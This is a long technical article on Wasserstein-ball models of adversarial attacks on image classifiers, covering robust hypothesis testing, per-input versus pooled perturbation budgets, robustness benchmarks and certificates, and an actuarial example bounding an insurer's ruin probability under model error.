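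In this example, preparing for an attack does not make the classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs. It does if the two classes have the same mean but different spreads. Suppose both means are 0, and the standard deviation is 1 for the narrow class and 2 for the wide one. By Frank's formula, the best classifier labels inputs "narrow" between −1.36 and 1.36 without an attacker, and between −2.35 and 2.35 with δ = 0.5.

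| Classifier answers "narrow" within | Failure rate, no attack | Failure rate, δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.36 of zero | 33.9% | 51.9% |
| 2.35 of zero | 38.9% | 45.5% |

Under attack, the original classifier is right less than half the time. The robust classifier does better under attack, but is five percentage points less accurate than the original on unaltered images.

### Robust tests, Strassen's theorem and equilibrium

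Pydi and Jog prove that choosing a robust two-class classifier is a case of robust hypothesis testing, an older problem in statistics. In that problem, a statistician sees one observation and must decide which of two sources produced it, knowing each source only approximately. Each hypothesis is therefore a set of distributions, and the statistician judges a test by its errors under the worst distribution in each set. For the classifier, the two sets are W-infinity balls, one around each class.

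The connection lets them use a theory Peter Huber and Volker Strassen published in 1973. The theory requires that, for any two regions, the worst-case probability of their union plus that of their overlap is at most the sum of their separate worst-case probabilities. W-infinity balls in Euclidean space meet this condition.

Strassen's theorem, which also settles whether a distribution lies in a W-infinity ball, gives the lowest failure rate that any classifier can achieve. Suppose the two classes are equally common, and pair each low input with a high one. If the two members of a pair are at most 2δ apart, the attacker can move both to the point halfway between them, and the classifier must then get one of them wrong. Let s be the smallest share of pairs that stay more than 2δ apart, over all possible couplings. The attacker can then force a failure rate of at least

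(1 − s)/2

Strassen's theorem implies that the designer can hold the attacker to this rate. It equates s with the largest possible value, over all regions B, of the share of the high class inside B minus the share of the low class within 2δ of B. Take a region B that reaches this value and let the classifier answer "high" everywhere within δ of B. A high input that starts in B can't escape, and a low input can be mistaken for a high one only if it starts within 2δ of B. The failure rate is therefore at most (1 − s)/2. (If no region quite reaches the largest value, regions that come close to it give rates that come close to this one.)

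In the example with means −2 and 2 and δ = 0.5, B is everything above 0.5. It contains 93.3% of the high class, and 6.7% of the low class lies within a distance of 1 from B. The difference, s, is 86.6%, so (1 − s)/2 is 6.7%, as in the table. Earlier work proved the result for equally common classes. Pydi and Jog extended it to classes of different sizes by generalizing Strassen's theorem to piles with different amounts of sand.

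They also treat the attacker and the designer as players in a zero-sum game. In Euclidean space, the game has an equilibrium, where the attacker chooses a pair of attacked distributions, the designer chooses a classifier, and neither can do better by changing only their own choice. In the example, the attacker raises every low input by 0.5 and lowers every high input by 0.5. The threshold at 0 is the best reply to that attack, and no other attack within the limit makes that threshold fail more often.

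An attack can do as much damage without being part of an equilibrium. If the attacker moves only the inputs within 0.5 of the threshold, pushing each just across, the failure rate is again 6.7%. But a designer who knew about this attack could bring the rate back to 2.3% by swapping the labels in the two thin bands beside 0 where the attacked inputs have gathered. Shifting every input creates no such bands, so the designer cannot lower the failure rate this way.

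Frank and Niles-Weed point out that because an equilibrium exists, neither player gains an advantage by choosing first. The equilibrium also means that a designer can't lower the worst-case rate by switching between classifiers at random. Both conclusions assume that the designer can draw any boundary, but a real network can produce only some. They also depend on the hard limit on how far each input can move. Pydi and Jog contrast their theorem with a 2020 result by Pinot and co-authors, who found no such equilibrium when the attacker faces a penalty for moving inputs instead.

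### What the limit stands for

The limit of 8/255 is meant to keep the change unnoticeable. A person who looks at an altered photograph judges that photograph alone, so leaving a thousand others untouched doesn't let an attacker alter this one more without being noticed. A per-input budget therefore suits an attacker whose every input has to pass inspection, such as someone who uploads banned pictures past an automatic filter while moderators look at the same pictures.

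Attacks outside the laboratory are more varied. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, list stickers that mislead the recognition of stop signs, eyeglasses that defeat face recognition, and voice commands that people cannot hear. The inaudible commands are a good example of changes that escape notice, although the right measure of distance is what people can hear, not the largest change in any one number. The stickers and eyeglasses are poor examples because they alter a small part of the image a great deal, in plain sight. They work because passers-by don't find them suspicious.

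These cases support a common objection to the standard test, that real attackers need not keep their changes small and may attack only a few inputs. The radius and the metric, not the order, determine how large the changes can be. The proof that the two kinds of attack are equivalent requires only a set of permitted changes for each image, which could be "anything inside the outline of the glasses". An attacker with a sticker still has a per-input budget, because using a small sticker on one sign doesn't allow a larger one on the next. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, accordingly tries several metrics and sizes. It caps the largest change in any one input value at levels from 0.01 to 0.3 (8/255 is about 0.031), and also runs tests that cap the Euclidean distance or the sum of all the changes.

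A radius of 0.5 lets the attacker change every number in a photograph by up to 0.5, which is enough to turn any photograph into the same uniform grey. If the ten classes are equally common, no classifier can then get more than one image in ten right. A large radius under this metric is also a poor model of stickers, because it allows large changes everywhere else in the image.

The W-infinity ball also contains every distribution that results when an attacker alters only some images, each within the limit, and leaves the rest unchanged. P(D ≤ δ) is therefore an upper bound on the failure rate however many images the attacker alters. The fuller version of Strassen's theorem also covers an attacker who can alter a small share of images by any amount.

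An attacker who needs only one picture to get through cares less about the average failure rate than about whether that picture can be made to fail. The per-input test checks this for each image separately, which a pooled budget doesn't allow because the attacker's options for one image depend on how much of the budget the others have used.

The objection is strongest when the attacker can make a few large changes but has limited resources overall. A W-infinity radius large enough to allow those changes gives a bound that is far too pessimistic, as it did when the largest 1% of inputs rose by 5.

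### Robust accuracy in 2026

Classifiers still fail often under the standard attack. *Auto-ART* takes ten classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and their robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 range from 43.21% to 70.69%. The best of the ten therefore has a worst-case failure rate of at least 29%.

Faster training gives lower scores. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports a score of 50.45% for a small network, averaged over four runs, which is 0.46 percentage points above the best previously published fast method. The underlying method already scored about this well when it worked, but in half of its runs the network lost its robustness during training. The paper adds a safeguard that prevented this loss in all four runs.

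Robust classifiers also do worse on unaltered photographs, as in the example with unequal spreads. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), robust CIFAR-10 classifiers at this limit classify between 82% and 94% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 99.44% for an ordinary reference classifier. A substantial gap remains between robust and ordinarily trained networks of the same architecture, so weaker designs don't fully explain the difference.

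Measured robust accuracy can be too high but not too low, because every failure an attack finds is real, but it may miss others. Researchers therefore usually report results under AutoAttack, a set of several attacks. A stricter score, certified accuracy, counts only the images for which a program can prove that no permitted change causes a failure. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that accuracy under AutoAttack is never below certified accuracy. The true robust accuracy lies between the two.

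### From the sample to the population

Adversarial training fits a classifier to attacked versions of a sample of images, but the designer wants the classifier to resist attacks on images from the whole population. The sample differs from the population even without an attack, and W-infinity is a poor measure of that difference.

Suppose half the population are cats and half are dogs, and a sample of 1,000 images contains 510 cats. Turning the sample into the population requires changing 1% of its images from cats to dogs. The W-infinity distance is therefore at least the smallest distance between a cat image and a dog image, even though the sample has nearly the right proportions. The W1 distance is an average over all the images, and only 1% of them have to change from cat to dog. If the inputs are normally distributed, the W-infinity distance from any finite sample to the population is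 infinite, because the population has inputs arbitrarily far from every point in the sample. The W1 distance is still finite and tends to zero as the sample grows.

In September 2026, Kim and Kwon proved a bound that uses W1 in this way. Consider the classifier that is best under attack on the sample. Its excess risk is the amount by which its risk under attack, measured on the population, exceeds the lowest risk that any classifier could achieve there. They show that

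excess risk ≤ 2 × max(2, L) × W1(sample, population)

Here L is the most that the attacker's best result can change per unit of distance an image moves, and it depends on the model's penalty for movement. The W1 distance in the bound adds 1 to the distance between two images if their labels differ. The attacker is not allowed to change labels, but the proportions of labels in a sample can easily differ from the true ones.

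The proof compares the classifier fitted to the sample with the best one for the population. The fitted classifier is at least as good on the sample, so it can be worse on the population only because the sample and the population differ. Moving the sample onto the population, using a coupling with an average move of W1, changes each classifier's score by at most max(2, L) times W1. The gap between the two scores can therefore change by at most twice that amount, which gives the factor of 2.

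The theorem doesn't cover the hard limit of 8/255. It requires a smooth penalty for movement, such as (d/δ)^p with p greater than 1. This is the penalty from the duality proof with λ set to 1/δ^p, so against a classifier that gives each image one label, the attacker has the same reach as one with a hard limit of δ. However, the model subtracts the penalty for each move from the failure rate, so the risk is the average of max(0, 1 − (D/δ)^p). As p grows, the penalty for any move shorter than δ shrinks towards zero, and the model approaches the hard limit.

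The bound fails at the hard limit. Kim and Kwon give an example with three equally common classes, each concentrated at a single point, placed so that the attacker can barely bring all three together. No classifier can then do better than guess among three labels, so the lowest possible risk is 2/3. If one point moves even slightly farther away, the attacker can combine only the other two, and the lowest possible risk drops to 1/3. The W1 distance between the two arrangements can be arbitrarily small while the risk changes by 1/3, so no fixed multiple of W1 can bound the change.

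Even for smooth charges, the guarantee is weak for images. For inputs of d numbers, with d at least 3, Kim and Kwon's bound on the average excess risk shrinks like n^(−1/d) as the sample size n grows. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 numbers, so with 50,000 training images this factor is still 0.996, and halving it would take 2^3072 times as many images. Kim and Kwon also prove a version that replaces d with the dimension of the data, which helps if real photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixels allow. If that dimension were about 20, halving the leading term would still take about a million times as many images.

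## An attacker who shares one budget across all images

Suppose the limit of 8/255 applies to an average over the whole test set instead of to each photograph. The attacker can then leave some photographs alone and change others by more than 8/255. *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training* (Staib and Jegelka, 2017) proves that this attacker does at least as much damage as one with a per-input budget of the same size, and that the two do equal damage when the order is infinity.

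With n test images, the pooled attacker chooses an altered version of each one to make the average loss as high as possible, subject to

(sum over images of d(original, altered)^p) / n ≤ δ^p

In the true worst case, the attacker may split one image between two altered versions, as with the 14th parcel. Staib and Jegelka show that ignoring such splits changes the average loss by an amount that shrinks like 1/n.

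Staib and Jegelka also trained classifiers of handwritten digits against this attacker. Each training image started with an allowance of 0.1. At every step, the algorithm pooled the allowances of a small batch of images, found damaging changes to the images within that total, and set each image's next allowance to the amount it had used. The allowances spread out widely at order 2 but stayed close to 0.1 at order 7. They tested the classifiers only with per-input attacks, and ordinary adversarial training with a multi-step per-input attack gave the best results. They suggest that their algorithm may have missed the optimum, or that the classifier may have lost some per-input robustness in gaining resistance to the stronger attacker.

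### A price per unit of squared distance

A pooled budget is awkward to compute with because each image's allowance depends on all the others. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replace the limit with a price λ per unit of squared distance. The attacker can then treat each image x separately, looking for the altered version x′ that gives

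s(x) = maximum over x′ of [loss(x′) − λ d(x, x′)²]

The price played the same role in the duality proof for failure rates. By the same argument, every λ ≥ 0 gives a certificate, an upper bound on the damage of any attack with a W2 radius of δ:

worst-case average loss ≤ λδ² + average of s(x)

The bound is exact when δ equals the root-mean-square distance that the attacker chooses to move images at price λ.

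The certificate is valid only if s(x) is the true maximum. A program searches for this maximum by repeatedly moving the image in the direction that raises loss(x′) − λd² fastest. If this function has several peaks, the search may stop at a low one, and the certificate would then be too small. Sinha and colleagues avoid this by requiring the loss to be smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most some constant L per unit of distance. If λ is greater than L, the penalty curves downwards more sharply than the loss can curve upwards, so the function has a single peak and the search finds it quickly.

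Many networks use rectified linear units, which replace negative numbers with zero. The gradient jumps where a unit's input crosses zero, so no L exists. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst alteration for such networks is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to work in every case. They use exponential linear units instead, which are smooth.

A large penalty λ also means a small budget. If the loss near an image rises by g per unit of distance, an attacker who moves the image by m gains gm − λm², which is largest at m = g/(2λ), so doubling λ halves every move. The guarantee therefore covers only small attacks. With larger budgets the method becomes a heuristic, and Sinha and colleagues found that it did worse than rival methods there. Even at the penalty they used for handwritten digits, the surface had the required shape for only 98% of the training images.

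The certificate's bound on the average loss also gives a bound on the failure rate. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. That probability is at most 1/2 for any misclassified image, so the image's loss is at least ln 2 ≈ 0.693. If the certified average loss is 0.1, at most 0.1/0.693 ≈ 14.4% of images can fail.

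That figure applies to the test set. A certificate for the whole population needs an extra term for sampling error. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that this term may make the certificate too large for practical use where security is critical.

### How fast the loss rises

With a price, the tester learns only afterwards which radius the attack has used. Bai, He and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, start from the radius instead. Let V(δ) be the worst-case average loss and g the steepest rate at which an image's loss can rise per unit of distance. For orders above 1 and a small δ,

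V(δ) ≈ V(0) + δ × (average of g^q)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The error is small compared with δ. The formula comes from a 2021 theorem by Daniel Bartl and co-authors on the sensitivity of such problems.

The formula for g depends on the metric d between images. If d is the largest change in any one colour value, the attacker can change all 3,072 values at once, so g is the sum of the absolute values of the loss's partial derivatives. If d is the Euclidean distance, g is the Euclidean length of the gradient.

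At order infinity, q is 1. Every image moves by δ and gains gδ, so the average loss rises with δ at a rate equal to the mean of the slopes g. At order 2, q is also 2. With a penalty of λ times the squared move, the attacker moves each image by g/(2λ), and the budget fixes λ so that the root-mean-square move is δ. Each move is then δg/RMS(g), and the average gain is δ × (average of g²)/RMS(g), which equals δ × RMS(g).

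Suppose the loss has a slope of 1 at half the images and 3 at the other half. The W-infinity attacker moves every image by δ and raises the average loss by 2δ. The W2 attacker moves the first half by 0.45δ and the second half by 1.34δ, which raises the average loss by 2.24δ. If all slopes were equal, the two attackers would raise the average loss by the same amount to first order.

The formula also gives an attack. At order infinity, one step is the fast gradient sign method, a well-known attack from 2015, and many steps give projected gradient descent, the standard multi-step attack. At order 2, Bai and colleagues take 50 small steps and scale all the moves back together whenever they exceed the budget. They measure the distance by pairing each image with its own altered version. The result is never less than the true distance, so the attack stays within its budget.

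### Spending nothing on failures

Cross-entropy is a poor loss for this attacker to maximize. Its gradient is typically small for an image that the network classifies correctly with confidence and large for one that it confidently gets wrong, so an attacker who follows the gradient uses much of the budget on images that are already misclassified. This doesn't matter under a per-input budget, because any budget left over from one image can't be used on another.

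Bai and colleagues therefore adapt a loss based on the margin, the lead of the correct label's score over the next-best score, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. The loss is minus the margin for a correctly classified image. For a misclassified image they set it to zero, which makes it flat there, so the attacker spends nothing on it. They attacked robust CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench and averaged the accuracies:

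| Attack | Largest change in any value, 8/255 | Euclidean distance, 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| W-infinity, AutoAttack | 57.66% | 75.78% |
| W2, cross-entropy | 61.32% | 74.62% |
| W2, margin on all images | 79.00% | 78.69% |
| W2, zero loss on failures | 45.46% | 61.69% |

The W2 ball contains the W-infinity ball, so the true W2 accuracy cannot be above 57.66% in the first column or 75.78% in the second. Three of the four results in the middle rows are above those limits, which means those attacks missed failures that a per-input attack finds. With the corrected loss, moving from W-infinity to W2 raised the failure rate from 42.3% to 54.5% under the first metric and from 24.2% to 38.3% under the second.

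The order of the Wasserstein budget can affect which network looks better. On the leaderboard as it stood in 2023, two large networks had almost the same accuracy under the per-input attack at 8/255, 65.88% and 66.11%, but 50.55% and 59.34% under the W2 attack.

### The attack misses many failures

The worst-case adversary for a failure rate moves the images closest to failure just far enough to fail and leaves the rest unchanged. A gradient-based attack moves nearly every correctly classified image, so it wastes part of its budget on the many that never fail.

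Bai and colleagues measured some of this waste on 1,000 correctly classified images from ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs. They first used the Carlini–Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest change to each image that makes the classifier get it wrong. It succeeded on all 1,000, with a root-mean-square change of 0.000711. Their own attack, given the same value as its W2 radius, succeeded on 934. It took about 50 minutes, compared with four and a half hours for Carlini–Wagner, but it ran on a newer processor.

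Their CIFAR-10 results contain a larger shortfall. The second of the two large networks correctly classifies 88.74% of unaltered photographs, and 66.11% under the per-input attack at 8/255. That attack therefore breaks 22.63% of the photographs by moving each at most 8/255. A pooled attacker can make the same moves and leave the other photographs unaltered, which takes a W2 radius of at most √0.2263 × 8/255, or 3.8/255. The worst-case accuracy at a W2 radius of 4/255 is therefore at most 66.11%, but the W2 attack at that radius lowered accuracy only to 73.27%.

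A tester can avoid much of this waste by estimating every image's distance to failure and moving the nearest images first, as the adversary did with the parcels. The same distances give a failure rate for every order and radius. An attack can only overestimate the distances, so each rate is a lower bound on the worst-case failure rate.

### Can a first-order formula bound the failure rate?

Bai and colleagues also use the sensitivity formula to estimate accuracy without running a long attack. Let F be the average loss on images that already fail. Their bound is

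accuracy under attack / ordinary accuracy ≥ (F − V(δ)) / (F − V(0))

up to an error that is small compared with δ. With the loss that is zero on failures, F is zero, and the right side is the share of the average margin that survives the attack.

However, an attacker can cause many images with thin margins to be misclassified while barely lowering the average margin. Suppose half the correctly classified images have a margin of 0.1 and half have a margin of 0.9. If the attacker causes all the images with thin margins to be misclassified, the average margin falls from 0.5 to 0.45. The formula puts the surviving share of accuracy at 90% or more, but the true share is 50%.

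The loss changes gradually as an image crosses into failure, but the failure count jumps by one. The worst-case loss can therefore rise in proportion to δ, while the failure rate rises like δ^(2/3) when the distance to failure has a constant density near zero. For small enough δ, δ^(2/3) exceeds any fixed multiple of δ, so no first-order bound on the failure rate can hold in that case.

Bai and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that, for every distribution in the ball, the distributions of correctly classified and misclassified images each change in W2 by an amount that is small compared with δ. They interpret this as well-separated classes, where a small attack rarely succeeds. When the density near failure is constant, the adversary removes a share of about δ^(2/3) from the correctly classified images, all from the edge nearest failure. This changes their distribution by far more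 than the assumption allows.

As written, the assumption also fails when the classes are well separated. In the parcel example, suppose every parcel that passes through the machine becomes δ shorter and the others stay the same. No new parcel jams, and the new distribution is within the W2 ball. But the distribution of the parcels that pass has moved by δ, which is not small compared with δ.

A real gap between the two groups would give a better bound. If every correctly classified image is at least a distance m from failure, the attacker can add at most a fraction (δ/m)² of the images to the failures, as with any safety margin under W2. Growth in proportion to δ lies between the two cases and occurs when the density of D starts at zero and rises in proportion to distance.

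The figures for the network with 88.74% ordinary accuracy allow a rough test:

| Radius | Accuracy lost, W-infinity attack | Accuracy lost, W2 attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 3.98 points | 8.26 points |
| 4/255 | 8.66 points | 15.47 points |
| 8/255 | 22.63 points | 29.40 points |

Doubling the W2 radius multiplies the accuracy loss by about 1.9, while a first-order law predicts 2 and δ^(2/3) predicts 1.6. This is only weak evidence for the first-order law, because the W2 column comes from an attack that misses many failures. The W-infinity column is more informative, because it estimates how many images lie within each distance of failure. Each additional 1/255 of distance adds about 2% of images at first and about 3.5% between 4/255 and 8/255, so these data show no gap around the failure set. With a constant density of 2% per 1/255, the δ^(2/3) formula gives a loss of about 17 points at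 a W2 radius of 2/255, twice what the attack found.

The bound is therefore an approximation, useful mainly because it is fast. For the largest networks, AutoAttack takes 2,369 seconds per 100 images, while the bound and a matching one-step attack together take 1.46 seconds. Bai and colleagues report that at a W-infinity radius of 8/255, the supposed lower bound exceeds the measured accuracy for some networks. They suggest repeating the calculation with a five-step attack and distrusting the one-step figure if the two results differ much.

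### Training against the pooled attacker

In the 2025 follow-up, Bai and colleagues fine-tune existing robust networks against W2 attacks. In principle, the attacker's best allocation depends on the slopes of all 50,000 training images, and these change whenever the network does. The method estimates the overall root-mean-square slope from a random tenth of the training data and gives each batch a budget in proportion to its own slope.

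They trained five networks for up to 20 further rounds through the original CIFAR-10 data, and tested them at a radius of 8/255 in the largest change to any colour value:

| Network's original training | Unaltered images | W-infinity attack | W2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data, 2019 | 84.92% → 83.71% | 57.05% → 59.99% | 42.99% → 50.53% |
| Original data, 2024 | 86.54% → 85.44% | 60.14% → 62.12% | 43.76% → 53.42% |
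| Extra photographs, 2020 | 89.48% → 85.93% | 66.44% → 63.39% | 50.99% → 52.14% |
| 20 million synthetic images, 2023 (a) | 92.16% → 88.88% | 70.92% → 68.71% | 53.16% → 58.02% |
| 20 million synthetic images, 2023 (b) | 92.44% → 91.45% | 70.62% → 69.19% | 52.14% → 55.93% |

All five networks improved under the W2 attack and got worse on unaltered images. The two networks trained only on the original data also improved under the W-infinity attack, so part of their gain may come from further training of any kind. The other three lost some accuracy under that attack. The 2020 network had the worst trade-off, losing about three points both on unaltered images and under the W-infinity attack while gaining one point under the W2 attack. Bai and colleagues expect the method to help less with networks already trained on huge synthetic datasets, since the fine-tuning used only the original photographs.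 Both attacks in the table took only 20 steps, so the true accuracies under attack are probably lower.

Pooled budgets also do little to prevent robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack on new images peaks during training and then declines. In *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a medium-sized network on CIFAR-10 for 200 rounds. With ordinary adversarial training, accuracy under attack fell from a peak of 52.91% to 45.16%. With an existing method based on an order-1 budget, it fell from 53.23% to 46.60%, a decline only about one point smaller.

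Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to sampling error. To reduce it, they add a second budget, a limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which lets the adversary move the images and then give more weight to those with the highest loss. The decline then shrank to 3.4 points (from 51.95% to 48.58%), although the peak was also lower. They tested every network with per-input attacks, so the results don't show how well any of these methods resists an attacker with a pooled budget.

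### Who could have a pooled budget?

To use a W2 budget fully, an attacker must be able to alter many inputs, know which ones are close to failure, and shift unused budget from one input to another. The attacker in the 2023 paper by Bai and colleagues knows the network and the data distribution perfectly. An outsider who uploads one picture at a time has little of this knowledge or control.

A more plausible attacker is a firm that handles all the images before they reach the classifier. Suppose a client pays the firm to compress them and checks only the mean squared error over each month's batch. A dishonest firm would then have exactly a W2 budget, with Euclidean distance between images. The client could change this to a per-input budget by checking the error of each image.

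An attacker with limited time or money also has a pooled budget, though order 2 may not describe it. If the work of altering an image is proportional to the distance moved, a limit on total work is a W1 budget. Order 2 fits only if doubling the distance takes four times the work. Neither order fits if each image takes a fixed amount of work, such as opening a new account for each upload, because the budget then limits how many images change, not how far they move.

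If the attacker's total effort is fixed, the W1 radius also depends on the number of inputs. In the parcel example, a saboteur who can add a total of 100 cm has a W1 radius of 0.1 cm when the machine handles 1,000 parcels, but 0.01 cm when it handles 10,000 with the same mix of lengths. The failure rate that the saboteur adds falls to about a third, but the number of extra jams roughly triples because there are more parcels close to 60 cm to choose from. The total effort allowed by a radius fixed in advance, such as 8/255, therefore depends on the number of inputs.

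W2 is usually defended as a conservative choice, a set large enough to include whatever attack or change in the data actually happens, even if it doesn't describe any real attacker. Staib and Jegelka hope that the ball around the training sample will contain the true population, and Bai and colleagues cite general uncertainty about the data as well as attacks.

The envelope is most useful for mixed threats. Suppose 99% of images change by 2/255 and the other 1% by 20/255. A W2 radius of about 2.8/255 covers this, whereas W-infinity needs a radius of 20/255. But if the real attacker has a per-input budget of 8/255, using W2 at the same radius only makes the estimate more pessimistic. In the 2023 results, it raised the measured failure rate by 12 percentage points.

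An envelope also requires an upper bound on the failure rate, and an attack gives only a lower bound. The 45.46% average accuracy under W2 is therefore not guaranteed, since a better attack could reduce it. The certificate of Sinha and colleagues does give an upper bound, but it requires a smooth network and a penalty on perturbations large enough to keep the attack small.

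## An insurer whose model of claims is wrong

An insurer can go bankrupt if its model of claims understates the risk, even if nobody attacks it. *Applied Robust Performance Analysis for Actuarial Applications* (Blanchet, Lam and colleagues, 2017) measures this error by searching over alternative models for the one that gives the worst result. *Model Risk Measurement under Wasserstein Distance* (Feng and Schlögl, 2019) describes such a search as the work of a "fictitious adversary". Blanchet and Murthy apply the search to an insurer's chance of ruin in a case where the true process makes sudden jumps and the model has none.

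### The reserve and its Brownian stand-in

The insurer starts with capital u and collects premiums at a steady rate. Claims arrive at random, on average ν per unit of time, and their sizes X₁, X₂ and so on are independent. If N(t) claims have arrived by time t, the reserve is

R(t) = u + (1 + η)νm₁t − (X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N(t))

Here m₁ is the average claim, and η is the safety loading, the margin by which premiums exceed average claims. Ruin means the reserve falls to zero before a fixed time T. Actuaries call this the Cramér–Lundberg model, and there is no simple way to compute its ruin probability.

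A common shortcut replaces the claims with Brownian motion B(t), a continuous random path whose changes are normally distributed:

R_B(t) = u + ηνm₁t − √(νm₂) B(t)

where m₂ is the average squared claim. The Brownian model needs only two averages from the data, and its ruin probability, ψ_B(u), has an exact formula.

In Blanchet and Murthy's example, T is 100, ν is 1 and η is 0.1. Claims follow a Pareto distribution with tail index 2.2, so a claim exceeds x with probability x^(−2.2) for x above 1. The average claim is about 1.83 and m₂ is 11. Over the period, the insurer expects to gain 18.3, with a standard deviation of 33.2.

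If the insurer starts with 250, ruin in the Brownian model requires its capital to fall about eight standard deviations below the mean. In the true process, a single claim can cause ruin. The expected number of claims large enough to wipe out the starting capital and the gains so far is about 0.0005, so the ruin probability is also roughly 0.0005.

### A ball around Brownian paths

An input is now the whole path of the reserve from time 0 to T. The distance between two paths is essentially the largest gap between them, in units of money. Blanchet and Murthy use the Skorokhod metric, which also allows small shifts in time for a small penalty. Without these shifts, two paths with the same jump at slightly different times would differ by the full size of the jump.

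The failure set contains every path that touches zero. A path's distance to failure, D, is its lowest reserve, because lowering the whole path by that amount ruins the insurer and no smaller change does.

A Kullback–Leibler ball would be useless here, because Brownian paths never jump and the divergence from Brownian motion to any process with jumps is therefore infinite. Feng and Schlögl illustrate the problem with a model that gives a borrower's credit rating next month as A+, A− or BBB+, with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. Moving 5 percentage points from A+ to BBB+ gives a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.01. Moving them to BBB instead, one grade lower, makes the divergence infinite, because the model gives BBB no probability. If each grade counts as one unit of distance, the order-1 Wasserstein distances are 0.15 and 0.20.

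### Estimating the radius from claims

Blanchet and Murthy use a coupling to bound the W2 distance and so find a radius large enough to cover the true process. The coupling comes from a 1993 construction by Davar Khoshnevisan, which embeds the claims in a Brownian path.

The algorithm draws a Brownian path and a list of claim sizes. It follows the path until it has fallen by X₁ from its highest point, and records a claim of that size. It then restarts from there, measuring the fall of X₂ from the new highest point, and continues this way through the list. A time change makes the recorded path rise steadily between these drops, like a reserve fed by premiums. Blanchet and Murthy repeat this to get many pairs of coupled paths, average the squared gaps between them, and use a confidence interval around the average to set the radius.

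Pareto claims make this average hard to estimate. Half of m₂ comes from claims above 32, which are one claim in 2,048, and a quarter comes from claims above 1,024, which are one in about 4 million. A sample of ten thousand claims will usually contain none above 1,024, so the estimated radius will tend to be too small. The usual confidence interval doesn't correct for this, because it relies on the central limit theorem, which here requires the average fourth power of the claims to be finite. With a tail index of 2.2, that average is infinite.

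If a path jumps by J, any continuous path must be at least J/2 away from it just before or just after the jump. Under any coupling, the root-mean-square gap is therefore at least half the root-mean-square size of the largest claim in the period. In this example, the W2 radius must be at least 13.1.

### A cut in starting capital

The W2 adversary ruins every path whose lowest reserve is within its reach, r*. The worst-case ruin probability is therefore the probability that a Brownian reserve falls to r* or lower:

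worst-case ruin probability = ψ_B(u − r*)

An insurer can thus allow for model error by pretending to have less capital than it does. Blanchet and Murthy compare the results with a reference value, a standard approximation to the true ruin probability that becomes exact as capital grows:

| Starting capital | Brownian estimate | Reference value | Effective capital, u − r* | Robust bound | Bound ÷ reference |
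|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.2% | 1.6% | 28.23 | 22.9% | 14.7 |
| 100 | 0.043% | 0.40% | 50.78 | 4.9% | 12.3 |
| 150 | 4 in 10 million | 0.17% | 62.76 | 1.8% | 10.7 |
| 200 | 5 in 100 billion | 0.094% | 69.40 | 1.0% | 10.8 |
| 250 | 7 in 10¹⁶ | 0.059% | 74.29 | 0.65% | 11.0 |

At a capital of 250, the Brownian estimate is about a trillionth of the reference value, and the robust bound is about 11 times that value.

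The exact formula reproduces the Brownian column. Blanchet's 2017 slides, *Optimal Transport in Risk Analysis*, repeat the ratios for capitals of 100 and above, but give the tail of the claims as (1 + x)^(−2.2), which doesn't reproduce the Brownian estimates.

No single radius produces all five effective capitals. At a capital of 100, the adversary moves 4.9% of paths by at most 49.22, so the average squared move is at most 118. At 250, it moves 0.65% of paths by about 166 each, so the average is about 180. The implied radii are 8.6 and 13.4. The lower one is below the floor of 13.1, so the bounds for smaller capitals are too low. At a radius of 13.1, the bound for a capital of 100 is 8.4%, about 21 times the reference value. For a capital of 250 it is 0.63%, close to the figure in the table.

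Blanchet and Murthy report that keeping the ruin probability below 1% requires capital of about 60 under the Brownian model and about 200 under the robust bound. The first figure should be about 70, because the table gives a Brownian ruin probability of 1.0% at a capital of 69.40. Even with that correction, allowing for model error roughly triples the required capital.

The allowance also affects how much risk the insurer should pass on. Suppose it can pay a reinsurer to cover a fixed share of every claim, and wants to minimize its expected maximum loss over the period. Under the Brownian model it should keep 66% of each claim, for an expected maximum loss of 17.63. Under the W2 budget it should keep 42%, for a worst-case expected maximum loss of 28.86.

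### No finite limit covers every path

Suppose the W-infinity distance between the true process and the Brownian one were some finite number δ. A coupling could then keep every pair of paths within δ of each other. Whenever the true reserve hit zero, its Brownian partner would fall to δ or lower, so for every starting capital

true ruin probability ≤ ψ_B(u − δ)

The right side has a Gaussian tail, so it eventually shrinks like e^(−cu²) for some constant c. The left side shrinks only about as fast as u^(−2.2), so for any δ, the inequality fails once u is large enough.

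At a capital of 250, matching the reference value of 0.059% requires a δ of about 153. At a capital of 1,000, the ruin probability is about 0.0025%, and matching it requires a δ of about 877. The required δ is always most of the starting capital, so it grows without bound as the capital increases.

The floor from the jumps leads to the same conclusion, since every pair of paths must be at least J/2 apart and Pareto claims have no maximum. Capping the size of each claim wouldn't help, because the number of claims would still have no upper limit, and its Poisson distribution also has a heavier tail than a normal distribution.

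A W-infinity ball of infinite radius contains every process, including one certain to ruin the insurer. If the insurer chose a finite radius, the ball would exclude the process that generates the claims.

### How heavy a tail each order allows

A Wasserstein budget of finite order allows moves of unlimited length if the longest ones are rare enough. The distance W_p from Brownian motion to the claims process is finite only if the mean of X^p is finite, where X is the size of a claim. So W1 is finite only if claims have a finite mean, and W2 only if they also have a finite variance. For Pareto claims, p must be below the tail index.

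With an index of 2.2, both conditions hold, though the second only just. The jump argument gives the smallest possible radius for each order, and so the lowest bound it could give at a capital of 250, where the reference value is 0.059%:

| Order | Smallest possible radius | Lowest possible bound at capital 250 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6 | 3.6% |
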